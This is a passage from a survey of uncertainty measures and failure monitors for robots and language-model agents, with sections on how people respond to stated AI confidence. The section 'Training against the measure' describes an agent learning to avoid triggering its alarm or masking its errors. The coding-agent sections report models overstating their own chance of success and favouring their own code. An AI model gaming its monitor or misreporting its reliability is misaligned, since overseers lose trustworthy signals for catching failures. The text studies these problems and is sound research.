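The crowd-navigation robot described earlier can adjust its margins as conditions change, because it soon sees where each pedestrian went. A language model usually gets no such feedback, so its threshold can become outdated without anyone noticing.

### Slowing down when unsure

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, made caution increase gradually with uncertainty, without a fixed threshold. A small drone and a radio-controlled car learned from camera images to avoid obstacles. For each possible path, an ensemble of neural networks produced scores f for the risk of a collision. The robot combined them into a cautious estimate:

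P = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f)

Here L(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) converts a score into a probability, and λ sets the degree of caution. The cost of a path includes P multiplied by the square of the speed. With a mean score of −2, P is 12% if the networks agree. If the standard deviation of their scores is 2 and λ is 1, P rises to 50%, about four times as much. The robot can offset the extra risk by driving at half speed, which divides the square of the speed by four.

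A drone that slows down everywhere would also have gentler crashes, so Kahn and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty estimate itself mattered by replacing it with a constant in simulation. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone no safer and worsened its performance, while a constant of 100 made it much safer but far less able to do its task. The version with real uncertainty estimates balanced safety and performance better.

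The real car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than a version that ignored uncertainty, at a similar overall speed. However, this result combines only two training runs per version. The real drone also crashed less, but took longer to approach its target speed. Kahn and colleagues warn that a robot may crash badly if its uncertainty estimates are too optimistic, and will stay too cautious if they are too pessimistic.

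Even an exact measure does not guarantee a good response, as the simulated car that received exact fault labels showed.

### A drone that predicts its vision failures

Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, built a monitor for a drone that flew through forest using one forward camera. The drone's vision system estimated the distance to nearby objects, and a planner chose among 78 possible paths, each five metres long. The monitor, a separate neural network, learned to predict from the camera images alone how badly the vision system would misjudge which paths were clear. To get the correct answers for training, the researchers flew with an extra pair of cameras that measured distance more reliably. They used 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation.

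If the predicted failure score exceeded 0.5, the drone stopped following its normal plan and moved up, down or sideways without turning, for three seconds at a time, until the score improved. The designers chose this response because turning and poor exposure were known causes of failure, and moving in a new direction could give the camera a better image.

With the monitor, the drone flew an average of about 1,000 metres before a pilot had to intervene. The monitor increased this distance more in dense forest. It raised alarms for overexposed images, fast turns and open ground unlike the training scenes. The researchers had no reliable distance measurements during these flights, so they could not count the false alarms.

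### Asking for help when several plans remain

A robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" may find a plastic bowl and a metal one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when such a robot should ask a person. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here".
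2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With a threshold of 0.3, the robot would ask for help at probabilities of 0.5 for the plastic bowl and 0.4 for the metal bowl, but would proceed alone at 0.8 and 0.1. The researchers set the threshold using 400 scenarios with known right answers, which took between 1.5 and 4 hours to label.

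The experiments compared KnowNo with a simpler method that keeps the most likely options until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. This level was tuned so that both methods chose the right plan equally often. The target success rate was 75% for sorting food on a table and 85% for tasks in an office kitchen. For sorting, the last column gives the share of steps at which the robot asked for help.

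| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

In the kitchen, the robot's plans met the 85% target, but its task completion rate did not. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out a correct plan, that its text description of the scene is right, and that the person gives the right answer. The method also required someone to stay nearby almost all the time, because the sorting robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

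When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, whose probabilities were biased towards the last two options, KnowNo still met its planning target, but it had to ask for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. When the threshold is calibrated, a poorer confidence measure makes the system ask more often without increasing the number of wrong plans.

### Reading sensor faults from learning rates

A monitor can also track how an agent learns. In *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta*, Günther, Ady and colleagues (2019) recorded 108 sensors on the Modular Prosthetic Limb for 30 minutes as it alternated between rest and movement. A separate GVF predicted each sensor's readings, and each feature had its own adjustable step size. They then replaced the readings of the four elbow sensors with artificial faults.

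The two faults changed the step sizes in opposite directions. "Stuck" sensors, which gave a nearly constant reading with a little noise, raised the largest step size from about 0.0026 to 0.005. The researchers suggest that the noise kept activating different features while the target hardly changed, so the agent had to relearn the same value for many features. "Broken" sensors, which gave only strong noise, lowered the average step size for the elbow predictions from 0.00065 to 0.00037, because there was nothing to learn.

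An alarm would therefore need both an upper and a lower limit. The fault might also be hard to locate, since stuck elbow sensors raised the step sizes for the other 104 predictions too. Günther and colleagues compared step sizes only at the end of each recording and did not test an alarm, so their results do not show how quickly one could detect a fault or how often it would be wrong. Adjusting the step sizes also limited the damage from broken elbow sensors, since an agent with fixed step sizes had about 2.6 times as much error on the healthy sensors.

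### Robot monitors in 2025 and 2026

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that computes a failure score from such a model's internal activations as the robot works. If the score passes a threshold set by conformal prediction, the robot aborts the task or a person takes over. *FailureSpot* (2026) also uses conformal prediction, setting its threshold from successful runs. This threshold varies during a task because scores can rise and fall even when nothing is wrong.

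Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested what happens when clutter, new objects or reworded instructions make the task differ from the calibration runs. As a remedy, they tried including runs with such changes in both the monitor's training and its calibration. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. A perfect monitor scores 1. π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA are the models controlling the robots.

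| Setting | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The remedy helped in all four settings, but on the real robot with π0, both monitors scored below an alarm that always sounds. Such an alarm does well on this measure when failures are common, and its score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the runs failed. The monitors' scores are averages over nine thresholds, so a well-chosen threshold might do better. Even so, a monitor calibrated under one set of conditions may not work under another.

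### Coding agents that review their own work

For language-model agents, the simplest monitor is another copy of the same model. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models, all current in early 2026, on 100 difficult software tasks. They had copies of each model estimate the probability of success before the attempt, during it and after reading the finished code, and told another copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

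| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC are uncertain, but the overconfidence is much clearer. Suppose a company sends code to a human reviewer only when the estimated chance of success is below 70%. With ordinary review, 72% of the failed attempts would not reach the human reviewer. Searching for bugs would reduce that to 45%, but cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. It would also add false alarms for GPT-5.2-Codex, because it lowered that model's confidence in good and bad code by almost the same amount.

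An alarm triggered by falling confidence would not have worked well either. Confidence fell during 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but by similar amounts in successful and failed tasks.

Overconfidence is common on shorter tasks as well. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested overestimated its success on 1,140 Python tasks, although the Claude models seemed to be getting less overconfident. Developers with access to a model's internals can instead use the activation-based classifiers that Mammen and colleagues tested, which add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway.

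### When the agent and its monitor fail together

The main weakness of self-assessment is that whatever misleads the agent may also mislead its monitor. For example, Kearney and colleagues studied a tracking predictor that could indicate a wall only after the agent had hit it, yet a monitor based on recent error would raise few alarms about this predictor. Similarly, a model that misunderstands a programming task may approve its own faulty code because it repeats the misunderstanding when it reviews the code.

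A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the earlier example, the first alarm missed 40 of 200 errors. An independent second alarm of the same quality would catch 32 of those, leaving 8, while one that missed the same errors as the first would catch none. However, two independent alarms would together flag about 956 correct predictions, up from 490 with one alarm.

Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent assessments. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 percentage points higher than code from another company's model, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's code above its own, and every combination was overconfident. When the study's three models made predictions before the attempt, they agreed on 87% of tasks, but 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of tasks,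 and 38% of those predictions were right. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence of success, though disagreement can be a useful warning.

Daftry and colleagues directly compared self-assessment with a separate monitor. They ranked images by reliability, using either the vision system's own variance or their separate camera-based network, and measured the error that remained after discarding the least reliable images. The separate network did better. They repeated the test with two other vision systems, and for the least accurate one, the system's own variance was close to useless while the separate network still worked well.

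The separate network had learned from the vision system's past mistakes, so it could recognise conditions that caused them even when the system reported low variance. It could also raise an alarm before the vision system had processed the image. But it used the same camera as the vision system, so neither could detect an obstacle that the camera did not show. Daftry and colleagues expect combining the network's predictions with the variance to work better than using either alone.

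### Training against the measure

A measure can also become less informative if developers train the agent to keep it low. If they penalise the agent every time U exceeds 10, it can avoid the penalty by making better predictions or by avoiding places where prediction is difficult. Sherstan describes an earlier method, by Gehring and Precup, that rewards an agent for seeking states where it expects small TD errors. This is sensible for safety, but a low alarm rate then partly reflects where the agent goes.

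If an agent learns its own features, training could also hide its errors. Suppose the average squared error is 50 in state A and zero in state B, and the agent visits B nine times as often. If training makes the features of the two states identical, U becomes 5 in both, and the alarm stops sounding in A even though the predictions there are no better. None of the monitoring studies above trained an agent against its own alarm, so they do not show how often this would happen.

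Kahn and colleagues' design avoids part of the problem because their networks learn only from recorded collisions, and the uncertainty estimate affects only the choice of path. But choosing the path that looks safest still favours paths whose risk the robot has underestimated, just as taking the highest of several noisy value estimates favours those that are too high. The robot will therefore be overconfident about the path it takes, and more so when it chooses among many.

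Developers can instead reward the agent for accurate self-assessment, as RLCR does by comparing the agent's stated confidence with whether its answer was correct. This requires known outcomes, and the agent may still misjudge its reliability on tasks unlike those in training. Developers can also keep a second measure out of training. If the trained measure improves while the second measure and the error rate in a random sample stay the same, the agent has probably learned to avoid triggering the alarm without becoming more reliable.

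## Explaining an agent's certainty to people

A monitor can respond to a certainty measure automatically, but a person who shares a task with an agent needs the information in a form they can use. Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022), in *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, argue that an agent must be able to explain a decision to itself before it can explain it to others. They mean that the agent should check whether each prediction is good enough to act on, using internal measures such as variance, UDE and step sizes. An agent must choose an action before it can justify it, and that choice often depends partly on its predictions. If it cannot tell good predictions from bad ones, it may clearly explain a decision that was based on a bad one.

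It is easy to explain what a GVF predicts, because its cumulant, policy and discount define the prediction. If the predictor is linear, its weights also show how much each feature contributed to a prediction. If a neural network produces the features, the weights no longer have an obvious meaning.

The paper draws its evidence from earlier studies of people working with learning machines, including artificial limbs, rather than from a new experiment. Participants repeatedly distrusted systems that acted on hidden predictions. When the predictions were visible, even as raw numbers, participants understood them and used them to make decisions. In a virtual-reality foraging task, people did better when sounds conveyed the machine's prediction of each object's value.

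### Feeling a collision before it happens

Parker, Edwards and Pilarski ran the clearest of these tests in *Exploring the Impact of Machine-Learned Predictions on Feedback from an Artificial Limb* (2019). Five able-bodied people used a joystick to swing a robot arm from side to side in a box 27 cm wide. They had to bring the arm close to each wall without pressing hard against it, while wearing a blindfold and listening to music that hid the sound of contact.

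Each person first practised for five minutes, while a GVF learned to predict the electrical load on the arm's shoulder motor over about the next 0.6 seconds. They then did the task three times:

1. With no feedback.
2. With a vibration on the shoulder when the load passed a threshold.
3. With the same vibration when the predicted load passed a threshold.

The average load was significantly lower with the predictive vibration than with no feedback (p = 0.031) or with the reactive vibration (p = 0.038). The reactive vibration was not significantly better than none, probably because it started only after the arm had hit the wall. The predictive version could also use a much lower threshold. It vibrated at a prediction of 900, which with γ = 0.92 corresponds to a steady load of 72, whereas the reactive version needed a load of 420 to avoid reacting to the noise of ordinary movement.

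Everyone did the predictive task last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The study also supports only half of Kearney and colleagues' argument. Users benefited from feeling a prediction, but the arm never assessed how reliable that prediction was, and a badly trained predictor would have produced the same vibration.

The researchers stopped the GVF from learning after the practice session. If it had kept learning, its warnings would gradually have disappeared as the user heeded them, because a user who avoids the walls produces no more high loads for it to learn from. Parker and colleagues suggest off-policy learning as a remedy.

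### Five factors instead of one number

A robot can also report how well it expects to do a whole task. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) divides this self-confidence into five factors. The examples in the table concern a driverless delivery truck that must cross a road network while another vehicle tries to catch it.

| Factor | Question it answers | What would lower it |
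|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of user intent | Has the system turned the person's wishes into the right task? | Unclear instructions about how much risk to take |
| Model and data validity | Does its model match the real world? | A pursuer that moves in ways the model rarely predicts |
| Solver quality | Is its planning method good enough for this task? | Too few simulated routes to find a good one |
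| Expected outcome | Are the likely results acceptable to the person? | A road layout with few escape routes |
| Past experience | How have similar tasks gone? | Earlier failures on the same roads |

Israelsen and colleagues use the example of an athlete to explain the difference between solver quality and expected outcome. A very capable athlete may know that the team is too far behind to win, while a weak and naive one may misjudge the team's chances altogether.

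The distinction matters because each problem has its own remedy. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a truck whose planner had not finished improving its route. Every simulated trip ended with a negative score, so the expected outcome was at its minimum of −1. That forecast was correct, but a supervisor who saw only it might have blamed the roads and cancelled the delivery, when the truck needed more planning time. A low score for solver quality would have shown the supervisor that the problem was the unfinished plan.

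The robot computes the expected outcome by simulating the task many times and comparing the scores with a minimum that a person has set. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) used a robot that lost 1 point per move, gained 100 for reaching its goal and lost 100 for falling into a crater. Suppose 80% of simulated runs reach the goal in 20 moves and score 80, while the rest end in a crater after 10 moves and score −110. With a minimum of 0, the good runs contribute 0.8 × 80 = 64 and the bad ones 0.2 × 110 = 22, which gives a favourable ratio of 64/22, or 2.9. If only half the runs succeed, the ratio falls to 40/55, or 0.73. The method converts these ratios to a scale from −1 to 1, and then to words such as "good" or "very bad".

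To judge solver quality, the robot compares its planner's simulated scores with those a trusted planner would probably get on the same task. A learned model estimates the trusted planner's scores, so nobody has to run that planner on every new task. A result of 1 means the two planners are equally good. The result also depends on how widely scores vary across tasks. In a toy example, the same slightly inferior planner got a result of 0.667 when scores ranged over 5 points and 0.002 when they ranged over 0.05.

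The other three factors are less developed. Israelsen and colleagues suggest ways to measure how well a model fits new data, but they know of no method for checking whether a task description covers everything the user cares about. Even the two finished factors require a model that can simulate the task, which many reinforcement-learning agents lack.

### DARPA's tests for competence reports

A robot can be highly self-confident and wrong, so its reports need checking too. The US defence research agency DARPA made this a requirement of its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme. As Israelsen and colleagues describe it, the programme asked research teams to specify measures of four properties:

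- **Coverage:** the report takes account of everything that affects the agent's competence.
- **Correctness:** the agent knows what effect each of these influences has.
- **Fidelity:** the agent predicts its level of competence accurately.
- **Reliability:** the agent maintains the level it has stated.

Researchers addressed fidelity by using the Brier score to compare a robot's stated chance of success with what then happened, in simulation or in real runs. The score measures the accuracy of the report rather than the robot's skill, so a truck that predicts certain capture and always gets caught has a perfect score of 0. Coverage is harder to test, because an evaluator would first need a complete list of everything that can affect the agent.

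### Showing people selected moments

Another approach is to show people what an agent does at revealing moments. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, select these moments from records that an agent can keep as it learns, such as visit counts, action counts and value estimates. They cut short video clips of four kinds:

- **Frequency:** situations the agent meets very often or very rarely.
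- **Certainty:** situations in which it nearly always takes the same action, or in which its actions vary widely.
- **Value:** situations it values at least as highly as every situation that can follow, or no more highly than any of them.
- **Sequences:** its most likely path from a low-value situation to a high-value one.

Certainty here depends on how evenly the agent spreads its choices. The measure is the entropy of those choices divided by the largest possible entropy, so lower values mean greater certainty. With four actions, it is 1 if the agent has chosen each a quarter of the time, and 0.12 if it has chosen one 97% of the time and the others 1% each. Because this measures consistency, an agent that always makes the same mistake counts as certain.

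The researchers tested the clips with *Frogger*, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river by jumping onto logs. They trained three agents. The first played well, the second could see cars from so far away that it became too cautious, and the third received such a large penalty for falling into the river that it never learned to cross it. They recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77, who believed they were watching human players. Each person watched six of the eleven types of summary and then judged how far each player could get and how much help it needed.

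The table shows how far the viewers' comparison of the three agents differed from the agents' actual records. A perfect match scores 0 and the largest possible difference scores 1.

| Clips shown | How far each player gets | How much help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Frequent and infrequent situations | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Certain actions | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain actions | 0.04 | 0.21 |
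| Low-value situations | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One sequence from low to high value | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| One clip of every kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |

No type of summary worked best for every agent and question. Clips of frequent situations gave viewers an accurate idea of how far the players could get but a poor idea of which players needed help. Adding clips of rare situations largely fixed this, but showing one clip of every kind worked badly. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the variety confused people and that the many clips of rare or uncertain moments made the players look worse than they were.

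None of the summaries conveyed the third agent's problem well. Viewers thought it needed practice everywhere, although its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs. The study also measured only what viewers believed about the agents, not whether they would rely on an agent at the right times.

### How people respond to a language model's confidence

People rely on an agent well when they accept its right answers and overrule its wrong ones. Confident wording can interfere with this. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that, averaged over several languages, people relied on about 65% of answers that expressed certainty. To estimate how often a person would accept a confidently worded wrong answer, the paper multiplies such reliance rates by how often a model is overconfident. The estimate was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much smaller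 Llama-3.1-8B.

An AI's numerical confidence does not always have much effect on people's decisions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with AI systems, and the system's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. But the paper also cites medical research in which diagnoses were more accurate when the AI gave confidence scores.

Longer explanations can do harm. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

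People also weigh a model's answer against their own certainty. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, from 27 participants, in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. When participants rated their confidence at 1 out of 5, they adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% when they rated it at 5. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for whether each answer was right. This small, exploratory analysis suggests that the same display could affect hesitant and confident users very differently.

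### Learning to correct a misleading signal

People can learn to correct for an overconfident model if they find out when it is wrong. *Learning to Trust* describes an experiment by Li and Steyvers (2026) in which 200 people watched coloured dots for one second, then saw a simulated AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence in that answer. They then judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. Participants saw the correct answer after each of 50 trials.

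The AI was right half the time. Each participant saw one of four versions of its confidence:

| Version of the AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, participants at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants still judged 60% or fewer of the later trials correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

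Most real systems would produce less favourable results than these. The distributions that Li and Steyvers used imply an AUROC of about 0.998 for the simulated confidence in the first three versions. The confidence figures could be too high or too low, but they separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, as System B's did in the earlier comparison of scores. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues asked to review finished work were far worse at separating the two, and practice cannot help users extract information that a confidence figure does not contain.

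Feedback is also scarcer in ordinary use. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gave people repeated experience with a language model that argued for either true or false positions. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people as often as one that had been right four times. In the last round without feedback, models changed the minds of 89% of participants who had been unsure of their answer and 44% of those who had been confident.

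Participants who received feedback relied less on the unhelpful model, but it still persuaded 61% of those who were unsure. It persuaded 21% of those who were confident, which was not significantly above chance. These experiments concern a model's past record rather than a displayed confidence figure, but they suggest that a user who never learns the outcomes is unlikely to notice if such a figure is misleading.

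### Robots that report to an operator

The evidence for robots is somewhat better. Israelsen and colleagues describe an online study in which 255 people supervised the delivery truck. For each map, participants could approve or cancel the trip. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a little for cancelling, and lost much more if the pursuer caught the truck. Participants who saw reports of both expected outcome and solver quality completed significantly more deliveries than the other groups. They trusted the truck only slightly more, which is reasonable because it often faced difficult trips.

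Conlon and colleagues tested what happens when the reports are wrong. They asked 155 people to guide a simulated robot past craters, either by driving it themselves or by letting it drive. On some tasks the robot first reported its confidence in reaching the goal. Some participants got reports based on the robot's simulations and others got reports chosen at random, without being told which.

Accurate reports significantly reduced the number of failed tasks compared with no report, but participants also abandoned more tasks. The reports did not significantly raise trust in the robot's reliability or capability. Better driving by the robot raised both kinds of trust by about one standard deviation.

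Participants did more of the driving themselves after the robot reported low confidence and let it drive more after it reported high confidence. Designers would want this response, but participants tended to follow the reports regardless of accuracy. A robot that overestimates its own reliability could therefore lead its operator to hand over control when it is about to fail.

### What certainty leaves unexplained

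A certainty measure indicates how far to trust a prediction, but not why the agent made it. For example, the predicted load for Parker's robot arm was the sum of two weights, one for the arm's current position and direction of movement and one that always applied. Those weights show which input produced the prediction. A visit count could also show that the arm had often been in that position, which would be a reason to trust the prediction. Neither the weights nor the count would show the user that there was a wall beside the arm.

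The *Frogger* agent that never crossed the river is a similar case. A visit count could show that it had a lot of experience of the riverbank, and an action count could show how consistently it stayed there. But it stayed because of the penalty its designers chose, which none of these measures records. Israelsen and colleagues accept this limit for their method, which takes the agent's decision-making process as given and assesses only whether it is good enough for the task, without trying to explain any particular action.

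Bhatt and colleagues (2021) nevertheless argue that communicating uncertainty is itself a form of transparency. One strong reason to agree is that anyone with a record of outcomes can test whether the stated confidence is well calibrated. A written explanation is harder to check. As Sun points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), it can be readable and persuasive without matching the process that produced the decision. Users may then trust the system more than they should.

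The value of this kind of transparency depends on the person's task. An operator with two seconds to take the controls mainly needs to know whether the robot is likely to fail. An engineer who has to prevent the next failure needs to know its cause, as does someone who wants to challenge a decision. Even when people only have to decide whether to rely on the system, a reason can help because they can compare it with what they already know, while a percentage alone has to be taken on trust. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.
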